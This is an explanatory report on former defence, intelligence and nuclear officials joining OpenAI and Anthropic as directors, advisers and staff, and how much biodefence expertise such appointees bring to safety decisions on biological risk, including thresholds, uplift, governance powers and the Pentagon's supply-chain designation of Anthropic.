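# Former defence officials as advisers to AI companies, and what biodefence expertise can do there

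## Background: dual-use AI, biodefence and the kinds of adviser

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some have appointed former defence, intelligence and nuclear officials as advisers, directors, trustees and staff. The risk of biological weapons is one reason such officials look useful. A model that helps a scientist develop a vaccine may also help someone make a biological weapon, and governments have employed specialists against these weapons for decades. Those specialists work in biodefence, the government effort to prevent, detect and respond to biological attacks. But most of the publicly known appointees come from military command, intelligence, cyber operations or the nuclear weapons complex. How much a former official can do about the biological risk depends on their work in government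 and the post the company offers.

### Why a general-purpose model is dual-use in biology

A technology is dual-use if it can be used for both good and harm. Biology was dual-use long before AI, because vaccine and weapons work draw on much of the same knowledge. Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national-security risks, now works at the research institute RAND. In a RAND podcast (2026), she explained how the problem carries over to AI. A model that reasons well about biological systems can support research, diagnosis and teaching, but the same reasoning could give a hostile user harmful ideas. AI agents that plan and carry out laboratory work make science more efficient and easier to reproduce, but they could also lower the barriers to dangerous experiments.

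A developer can leave some material about pathogens out of a model's training data, but much of what would help an attacker is ordinary laboratory skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Vaccine researchers need the same skill to work out why an experiment failed.

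OpenAI built its GPT-Rosalind series for drug discovery and other life-science research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), it trained that version to answer sophisticated biology questions that its general model would refuse, and relied mainly on vetting the organisations that could use it. The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, launched on 30 October 2026 and needed no extra training. It has the same weights (the parameters that determine how a model works) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Only the limits on its answers and the list of permitted users differ. According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of a set of questions about biological risk and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Because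 the two share their weights, much of the gap in correct answers probably comes from Astra's refusals. These results suggest that the same model holds both the useful and the dangerous knowledge, and that OpenAI mainly has to decide which questions to refuse and which users to trust.

How much danger this adds is uncertain. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. Part of the risk also lies outside the frontier developers. Researchers who surveyed 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Anyone can download many such tools, and a former official who advises OpenAI or Anthropic has no control over them.

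### What biodefence officials do

Biodefence includes intelligence work. Analysts try to find out which states or groups are working on biological weapons and how far they have got, and after an attack they would try to establish who carried it out. US officials treat the ability to identify the attacker as a deterrent in itself. In a speech in March 2026, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official in charge of biodefence, warned that those who use biological weapons "will regret their choice" (Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*).

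Threat reduction means dealing with weapons, materials and expertise at their source, often in another country and with its government's consent. The main US programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, grew out of the effort to eliminate the weapons the Soviet Union left behind. Andy Weber, who held an earlier form of Kadlec's post for five and a half years under President Obama, spent much of his career on this work. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Hon. Andy Weber*, he was a driving force behind removing weapons-grade uranium from Kazakhstan and Georgia, reducing biological weapons threats, and destroying Libyan and Syrian chemical stockpiles.

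Other officials develop countermeasures: vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and protective equipment that would reduce the harm from an attack. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program does this for the armed forces. Kadlec has recently joined with the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, to develop more countermeasures. Biodefence also includes outbreak response. Weber coordinated US leadership of the international Ebola response for the State Department. An attack and a natural outbreak can look alike in their first days, and much the same laboratories, surveillance systems and hospitals have to handle both.

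People in biodefence learn to plan in layers. In the RAND podcast, Guerra described a strategy that uses nine overlapping measures because an attacker might get round any one of them. Someone with that training would probably treat a model's refusals as one safeguard among several, and would want to know what other safeguards there are if the refusals fail.

### One post, and how much its title covers

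Weber's former post, Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear, Chemical and Biological Defense Programs, brings together most of this work in the United States. President Trump authorised "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense in September 2025, and the department now calls Kadlec, who holds the post, the Assistant Secretary of War for Nuclear Deterrence, Chemical, and Biological Defense Policy and Programs. He has authority over the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the department's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and over separate deputies for nuclear matters, for defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for policy on nuclear deterrence and countering weapons of mass destruction.

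The job began in 1951, when the Secretary of Defense gave the chairman of the military's liaison committee on atomic energy the rank of deputy for atomic matters. Between 1982 and 1996 it expanded to cover chemical and biological weapons, arms control treaties and threat reduction. The post was vacant from 1997 to 2001 because the administration wanted to abolish it and Congress opposed this. In December 2024 Congress expanded the job's nuclear duties again and made the holder the principal civilian adviser on nuclear deterrence.

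The title is therefore weaker evidence of expertise in biology than it seems. Kadlec gave his speech on biological weapons on 12 March 2026. The Department of War's *Department Leader Says Nuclear Triad Must Be Upgraded to Meet Dual Threat* records that five days later he argued before a House subcommittee for new missiles, submarines and bombers. Deborah Rosenblum, who held the post from 2021 to 2025, also served as acting deputy under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Her duties across the two jobs included chemical, biological and nuclear defence, contract administration, logistics, military installations and energy, according to WestExec's *Deborah Rosenblum*. A company that wants biodefence expertise has to look at what a candidate worked on.

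The gap is wider for officials from other fields. A general who has commanded troops knows how to plan operations and run a very large organisation. A cyber officer knows how intruders get into networks, which is useful for protecting a company's model weights from theft but is little help in deciding which biology questions a model should refuse. Nuclear security also deals with weapons of mass destruction, but its central task is to guard material that is rare, hard to produce and possible to count. Pathogens occur in nature, and hospitals and universities routinely use many of the skills and much of the equipment for handling them. A nuclear official brings long experience with secrets, safeguards and deterrence, but would still need a biologist's advice.

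Biodefence specialists also disagree, so a company that appoints only one may hear only one side of an argument. In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense* (2026), Al Mauroni, who writes on policy towards weapons of mass destruction, complained that people in government and think tanks go "to great lengths to exaggerate" the challenge that infectious organisms pose.

### The terms of a safety decision

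Inside a company the biological question turns into decisions about particular models: whether to release one, to whom, and with what protections.

Uplift is how much using an AI model, rather than other sources, increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. In an invented example, if 10 in 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a laboratory task with the internet alone, and 25 in 100 complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, reports that in May 2025 Anthropic measured uplift against the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI against the tools of 2021. Fixing the baseline year stops a developer from calling a model harmless merely because other tools have improved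 as well. After enough years, though, the baseline no longer reflects the resources available to an attacker.

A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help them. One example describes a small group with basic scientific training, money and a year to spend, which asks a chatbot for help whenever a laboratory step fails. A state programme with expert teams needs a different threat model and different tests, because a system that greatly helps a novice may add little for an expert, or the reverse. Experience of foreign weapons programmes is most relevant to state programmes, but developers' thresholds have mostly concerned novices.

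A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires; OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published one, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face.

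A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Under the version of OpenAI's framework in force in May 2025, a model reached "High" in biology if it gave novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reached "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the work without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI placed both GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-6 at High. In September 2026, it placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level in any field, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

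According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a company whose model crosses the threshold has to decide whether its safeguards make further training or release acceptable, and should pause or restrict the model if they do not. Developers prefer capability thresholds to those based on risk or computing power because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a biological attack, and the computing power behind a model is a poor guide to what it can do in a laboratory.

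The Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody has settled what counts as "significant" uplift, so developers must use their judgement. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic put stronger biological safeguards on new models without definitive evidence that the models had crossed the threshold, because they could not rule it out. An experienced outsider could help with such decisions if the company asks in time.

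### Five posts at a company

People may speak loosely of an "adviser" when they mean any of the following:

- An advisory council member belongs to a group that the company appoints to give advice, and has no legal power over its decisions.
- A director sits on the company's board, with a vote and legal duties to the company.
- A trustee, in this context, belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that can elect directors to Anthropic's board.
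- An employee works inside the company under its managers, for instance on the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.
- A contractor sells the company a defined piece of work, such as a set of test questions or an attempt to get past a model's safeguards.

One person may advise several organisations at once. Weber's profile lists two government bodies (the defence research agency DARPA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory), the biotechnology company Ginkgo BioWorks, and several other companies and non-profits. Rosenblum is now a senior adviser at the consultancy WestExec.

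### The revolving door and the government bodies involved

The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government posts and the companies that government buys from or regulates. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Regulatory capture occurs when public policy serves the regulated industry rather than the public. The revolving door is one suspected cause of capture, but either can exist without the other. An official may join a company and change no policy, and regulators may be won over by an industry that has hired none of them.

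Three government bodies come up repeatedly in connection with these appointments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for national-security risks. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar work for the British government. OpenAI names both among its biosecurity partners in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and material.

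## Who has been appointed, and why

Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, is probably the best-known former security official at a frontier developer. He ran the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and commanded US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. OpenAI appointed him to its board in June 2024, a few months after he stepped down. It said he would help protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

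A more recent recruit is Dan Driscoll, who resigned as Secretary of the Army in September 2026. On 2 November OpenAI announced that he would fill a new post, senior counsellor for national security modernisation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role*, 2026). Two other former Pentagon officials already worked there: Sasha Baker, the head of national security policy, and Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security work for the company's public-sector business, OpenAI for Government. Both spoke at a staff meeting in February (Fortune, 2026).

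Anthropic's largest set of appointments is its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which it announced in August 2025 with eleven initial members (Anthropic, 2025). In 2026 it also hired James Baker, the former head of the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank on long-term trends, according to Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*.

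| Name | Last known government post | Company post | Date | Stated purpose or duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA and commander of US Cyber Command | OpenAI, director | June 2024 | Help protect the company from sophisticated attackers |
| Eleven council members (listed below) | Various | Anthropic, advisory council | August 2025 | Identify national-security uses of AI, deepen partnerships with government, support industry standards |
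| Sasha Baker | Official at the Defense Department and the National Security Council | OpenAI, head of national security policy | In post by February 2026 | National security policy |
| Katrina Mulligan | Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for special operations and low-intensity conflict | OpenAI for Government, head of national security | In post by February 2026 | National-security partnerships with government |
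| James Baker | Director of the Office of Net Assessment | Anthropic, strategist-in-residence | 2026 | Lead analysis of how AI affects US institutions and competition with China |
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI, senior counsellor | November 2026 | Advise OpenAI's leaders and partners on using AI for national security and cybersecurity |

Many less prominent officials have made the same move. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic in August 2026, and more than 100 across the AI industry. These figures cover more than security officials, since they include people from the Commerce, Justice and State departments, and they leave out anyone who served only under President Trump, such as Driscoll. The Revolving Door Project is an advocacy group that wants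 a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts.

### What the appointees know about

Anthropic chose its council members from several parts of government:

| Council member | Main government post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri, member of the Intelligence Committee | Congress |
| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana, chair of the Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense | Congress |
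| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson | Congress |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer | Congress |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Congress |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under President Trump | Nuclear security |
| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under President Biden | Nuclear security |
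| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Intelligence |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the NSA | Cyber operations |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | Law |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting Secretary of Defense | Defence management |

The two nuclear officials come closest to expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Hruby worked on nuclear weapons science, non-proliferation and arms control, and Gordon-Hagerty on nuclear security and counterterrorism. None of the eleven biographies includes anything about biology or biological weapons. Anthropic said it expected to announce more members in the following months, so the council may now be larger.

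The other appointments follow the same pattern. Nakasone's field is cyber operations, Driscoll's is running and equipping an army, and James Baker's is long-range strategy. There is no clear public case of a career biodefence official becoming a director, council member or senior employee of a frontier developer. The companies may still have such expertise, because they do not publish full lists of their staff and contractors, and they would be unlikely to announce the hiring of a specialist who writes test questions about pathogens.

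Some recruits from government have no military or intelligence background. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI at CAISI under two administrations, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. His government job was probably closer to the daily work of testing models than a general's or a senator's, but his field is AI safety, not biology.

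The biodefence officials whose later careers are publicly known went to work outside AI companies. Rosenblum went to WestExec, and Paul Friedrichs, who ran the White House's pandemic office, went to RAND. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, went to Flagship Pioneering, a firm that founds biotechnology companies. Weber's work for Ginkgo BioWorks is perhaps the closest to an exception, but Ginkgo is not a frontier AI developer. These are only a few cases, and they do not show whether AI companies never asked such people or were turned down.

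An episode from Panjabi's time in government suggests what the companies may be missing. In 2023 the H5N1 influenza virus infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls that he advised waiting. His team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would be the signal to act, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases. If the virus had been spreading, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

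Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI and biology, with observable events and the response to each agreed in advance. One of his triggers is evidence that someone without advanced training has used AI to solve an experimental problem that used to need an expert's judgement. Another is an order to a DNA synthesis company for a dangerous AI-generated sequence. Unlike most capability thresholds, these triggers depend on events in laboratories and at suppliers, and an official who has run disease surveillance would know where to look for them.

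### Technical knowledge and credibility

The companies' announcements are the best public evidence of why they recruit former officials, though companies naturally give the reasons that sound best. The announcements are much stronger evidence for some motives than for others.

Technical knowledge is a good explanation for Nakasone's appointment. OpenAI named a specific danger, attacks by capable intruders, and chose someone who had spent years dealing with it. Technical knowledge could also explain the appointment of Luber, who worked for 38 years as a civil servant on cybersecurity and threats from foreign states.

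It is less clear what technical work Anthropic wanted from the two nuclear officials. The company was already developing nuclear safeguards for AI with the National Nuclear Security Administration. Both women had led that agency and could help with this work. Anthropic had also asked the Department of Energy's nuclear experts to check whether its models might reveal sensitive information about nuclear weapons. But when it described the council's role, it gave members no specific part in the nuclear checks, or in the biological tests that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute were running on its models. It wanted help with partnerships, with industry standards for responsible national-security uses, and with finding applications "ranging from cybersecurity to intelligence analysis to scientific research".

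Driscoll brings a different kind of knowledge, more about customers than about threats. OpenAI wants him to help its teams understand what security organisations need in their daily operations. Mint's *Who is Dan Driscoll?* links his appointment to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers can use them. Mint and The Straits Times list cybersecurity among his duties, but nothing on biology. In May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers and US government partners access to its life-science model, but it has not publicly linked that programme to any of the former officials in the table.

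Credibility is harder to test as a motive, because no company would announce that it had hired someone for their reputation. The timing of Nakasone's appointment suggests it may have been one, though. OpenAI was still rebuilding its board after a period of upheaval, and it also put him on its new Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) interpreted the appointment as an attempt to convince sceptics that the company was doing enough to make its models safe.

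How much such an appointment reassures sceptics depends on who they are. A former head of the NSA might reassure a government customer that OpenAI can keep secrets, but he would do less to reassure a virologist who worries about what a stranger could learn from the model. Such appointments make some people more suspicious. The Revolving Door Project regards recruiting former officials as one of the industry's tools for getting weak regulation and lucrative contracts.

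### Government sales

The evidence for the sales motive is much stronger, at least for Anthropic's council and for Driscoll. When Anthropic launched the council, it listed its recent business with government: models built only for US national security customers, a $200 million partnership with the Defense Department, and access for 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It had also offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, presumably hoping that agencies would come to depend on it and pay more later.

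Several members know how government buys things. Shanahan's expertise includes defence acquisition, and he spent more than three decades at Boeing. Tester chaired the subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion in defence and intelligence spending. Their backgrounds would be valuable to a company trying to win and keep defence contracts, but would not help much with deciding whether a model is safe to release.

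Two months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI had launched its own government business, OpenAI for Government, with a Defense Department pilot worth up to $200 million as its first partnership (OpenAI, 2025). The work ranged from health care for service members to cyber defence. Driscoll fits this business closely because, as Army secretary, he pushed for commercial software in place of custom-built military systems and tried to cut red tape for drone developers.

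Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, sees OpenAI's hiring of Driscoll as part of a trend. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says that OpenAI recruits senior officials to improve its relationship with government and "strengthen their business in dealing with the government agencies". Rogelberg places Driscoll in a sequence that began with Nakasone in June 2024 and continued later that year with OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, a defence company, on countering drones. Lee is an outside observer, but his explanation matches the duties OpenAI gave Driscoll. It fits Nakasone less well, because OpenAI said it wanted him to help protect against attackers.

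Anthropic's $200 million partnership with the Defense Department seems too small on its own to explain such a senior council. The company has raised $65 billion, more than 300 times as much, in a single funding round. But defence work may grow, and a company that the Pentagon trusts may find it easier to sell to banks, hospitals and allied governments.

### Access to policymakers

The membership of Anthropic's council makes more sense if the company also wanted access. It includes a Republican and a Democratic former senator, advisers to a Republican speaker and a Democratic majority leader, and heads of the same nuclear agency from the Trump and Biden administrations. A company interested only in nuclear expertise would have little reason to balance the parties so evenly. Anthropic described the members as "bipartisan" and said they would help deepen its partnerships with the public sector.

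Access can mean advice or contact with officials. A former adviser to the speaker can explain how a bill is likely to move through the House, or suggest which official a company should talk to. He might also contact former colleagues on the company's behalf. The announcement does not distinguish between the two, although the rules on former officials treat them very differently.

OpenAI expects Driscoll to deal more with people outside the company, including government officials, industry leaders and universities, and to work with allied countries on what it calls "democratic AI". He had recently travelled around Europe for talks on ending the war in Ukraine and met Russian officials in the Middle East. His access to foreign governments may be as useful to OpenAI as his access to the Pentagon.

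These companies also reach policymakers through lobbyists. The Revolving Door Project reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and another $660,000 on outside lobbying firms. Anthropic spent $3.53 million and $1.54 million, respectively. Because lobbyists can already provide introductions, a company probably gains most from a former official who can help it understand government better or give it a reputation for seriousness.

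### Political risk and the supply-chain designation

A government can also do a great deal of damage to an AI company. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", and the company objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at the end of February that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

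A supply-chain designation is meant to protect government systems from products that someone might sabotage or manipulate. It hurts a company well beyond its direct sales, because the government can also stop government contractors from using the product in their government work. A contractor may then have to find, report and remove any use of Claude in that work.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first designation, finding that it was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also granted a permanent injunction, as National Law Review's *D.C.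 Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports.

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law is concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block functions the military needed. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Defense Department work, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

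That designation remained in force in late November 2026. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer were more cautious, noting that such requests usually fail but that the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

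The dispute gives companies an obvious reason to want people who understand the Pentagon, but little evidence that appointing them works. Anthropic's council was six months old when Hegseth announced the designation, and its members included a former acting defence secretary and a former chair of the Senate's defence spending subcommittee. They may have softened the dispute in ways outsiders cannot see, but they did not prevent it. Former officials know the institution and many of its permanent staff, but this decision came from the president and the defence secretary of the day.

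OpenAI was negotiating with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with it collapsed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon announced a deal. He also asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. Fortune reported that Sasha Baker and Mulligan both spoke when OpenAI discussed the matter with its staff, and that one of them explained why relations between Anthropic and the government had broken down. Former officials can help a company understand what its customer wants, but it is not publicly known whether these two helped secure the deal.

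The appointment of a civilian, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is the clearest sign that Anthropic wants protection from political risk. Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had worked in the Obama White House, became the company's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. He gave up his seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the job. His duties include managing relations with the US government, and Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* describes the task as finding common ground with the Trump administration. By then, in addition to the designation, the administration had used export controls to stop Anthropic, for a time, from selling its most capable models to foreigners.

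James Baker also joined Anthropic after the designation, but he was hired to do research and has no stated role in repairing relations with the Pentagon. Driscoll left the Army after months of tension with Hegseth, so he would be a strange choice if OpenAI mainly wanted protection from Hegseth. He could be more useful with Congress, allied governments or under a later defence secretary.

Former officials can also help a company without being appointed by it. On 20 October, 17 former senior security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found reasons afterwards, and that the ruling would discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards. MeriTalk names five of the signatories, including the former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, and none of the five was among the council's first members.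 Their independence probably made the argument more persuasive than it would have been coming from Anthropic's own advisers.

### Why officials accept

James Baker has explained his move more fully than any of the other recruits. He told Washington Technology that people were not thinking enough about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than their makers expect. He thinks the greatest risk is to "the long-term viability of present institutions in war and in peace", and said he had come to Anthropic partly to study this. He had worked on related problems for years, and in 2016 his office produced a study of how robotics and AI would make warfare cheaper and faster and erode the advantage of very expensive weapons. At Anthropic he can continue this work close to the people building the systems.

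Driscoll's explanation is shorter and more conventional. He said he was joining OpenAI to help the United States and its allies use the technology "responsibly, for the people who keep us safe". This fits his record at the Army, where he promoted drones and commercial software. An official who thinks the government adopts technology too slowly may see a supplier as a better place to push for change.

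Both men also had reasons to look for work. The Pentagon closed Baker's office in March 2025 and reopened it in a smaller form that October. Driscoll resigned after disagreements with Hegseth over promotions and the scale of modernisation. Many of the former Biden officials counted by the Revolving Door Project were political appointees, who normally lose their jobs when a new administration takes over. These experienced people became available just as the AI companies were expanding their government business, so the number of moves reflects their availability as well as the companies' demand for them.

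Money is presumably another reason, but its importance is hard to judge. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether council members receive a fee or shares. Full-time staff at private companies usually earn well above government pay, and shares in a company whose value is rising could be worth far more than the salary. An official could accept the same offer to influence AI or to become rich, and in either case would have no reason to mention the money in a press release.

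Officials who join AI companies can later return to government. The Revolving Door Project worries that former Biden officials will take senior posts under the next Democratic president and bring the industry's views with them. The prospect of returning could also encourage officials to join a company, since a few years at OpenAI or Anthropic would be useful experience for anyone who later wants to run AI policy.

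Serving on an advisory council is a smaller commitment. When Anthropic announced its council, Shanahan was running Spirit AeroSystems, an aircraft parts manufacturer, and sat on the boards of two other companies. Fontaine was the chief executive of a think tank and already a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Hodges and Kuiken still had government roles as members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. They held these roles while advising Anthropic, which wants to help the United States compete with China.

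## What power each kind of post carries

A director can vote to dismiss the chief executive, while a member of an advisory council may not hear about a release until the public does. The table compares the five posts on six points. It relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents, and on ordinary company practice where those documents don't cover a point.

| Post | Access to information | Vote | Power to stop a release | Freedom to speak publicly | Who can remove them | Pay |
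|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council member | Whatever the company chooses to share | None announced | None announced | Depends on a private agreement | Presumably the company | Anthropic announced no terms |
| Director | Board papers and reports from management | One vote on the board | At OpenAI, through the safety committee or the full board; at Anthropic, through the board | Restricted by duties of loyalty and confidentiality | At OpenAI's company, the nonprofit's board; at Anthropic, the Trust or the stockholders, depending on the seat | Usually fees, shares or both |
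| Trustee | Depends on Anthropic's trust agreement | A vote among the trustees on who fills most board seats | None directly | Depends on the trust agreement | Trustees choose their successors; terms last one year | Anthropic calls them "financially disinterested" |
| Employee | Widest for those who run the tests | None | Can recommend a delay | Restricted by contract, with legal protection for some warnings | Managers | Salary, usually with shares |
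| Contractor | Whatever the job requires | None | None, though their results may lead to a delay | Restricted by contract | The company, by ending the contract | Fee |

### Advice without a vote

When Anthropic announced its advisory council, it published nothing about how long members would serve, whether they could see test results or whether they had a vote. Private contracts may cover some of this, but under the public terms a member could ask to see the results of a biological test and had no right to receive them.

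The council's stated aims do not include release decisions either. Anthropic wanted the council to help the United States and its close allies keep "enduring technological advantages". A member who argued for holding back a useful model would be giving advice that Anthropic had not publicly asked for and would not have to answer, though the company might welcome it.

Advisers also have fewer legal duties than directors. Directors owe the company care and loyalty, and shareholders can sue them for neglecting those duties, while advisers usually owe only what their contracts require. This suits people with several other jobs, and it may lead to blunter advice, since advisers do not have to defend the company's decisions afterwards. But it also means that nobody has to record the advice or explain why the company ignored it.

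An adviser's last resort is to resign and explain why. But companies normally ask outsiders to sign a confidentiality agreement before showing them anything sensitive, so the advisers who know most about a model's dangers are probably the least free to describe them.

A retired analyst of foreign weapons programmes also remains bound by secrecy agreements after leaving government. The analyst may know that a particular route to a weapon is practical but be unable to tell the company why. The company would then have to take the warning on trust or find someone with a security clearance who could check it.

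### OpenAI's directors and their safety committee

Directors have much more power. At OpenAI, most of their power over releases lies with the Safety and Security Committee, which began as something close to an advisory body. When the company announced the committee in May 2024, its task was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors who led it, even though it would review his decisions.

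In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Nakasone, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases.

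OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 gave the committee a firmer legal basis. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and now wanted its business to become a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they supervise charities on the public's behalf, and they agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

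According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee stays within the nonprofit and can require further safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This could be important for biological risk, because tests measure the dangers their designers thought of, and a director with the right experience might worry about one they missed. The committee could act on that worry without first proving that the model had crossed a threshold.

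The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives everything the company's directors receive. The chair cannot be one of those directors, so at least one member of the committee has no duty to the company's shareholders. Delaware also required the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who is not on the company's board. Christiano, who sits on the nonprofit's board and is only an observer on the company's, seems to meet that condition.

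OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. They must disregard what a delay would cost investors, an unusual duty for company directors.

The commitments still have gaps. OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's consent. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can give up. Neither state required anyone on the committee to understand biology, and none of the four members in 2024 came from that field.

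Outside critics disagree about how much the commitments are worth. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original restructuring, welcomed the duty to put the mission first as "a critical foundational requirement". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

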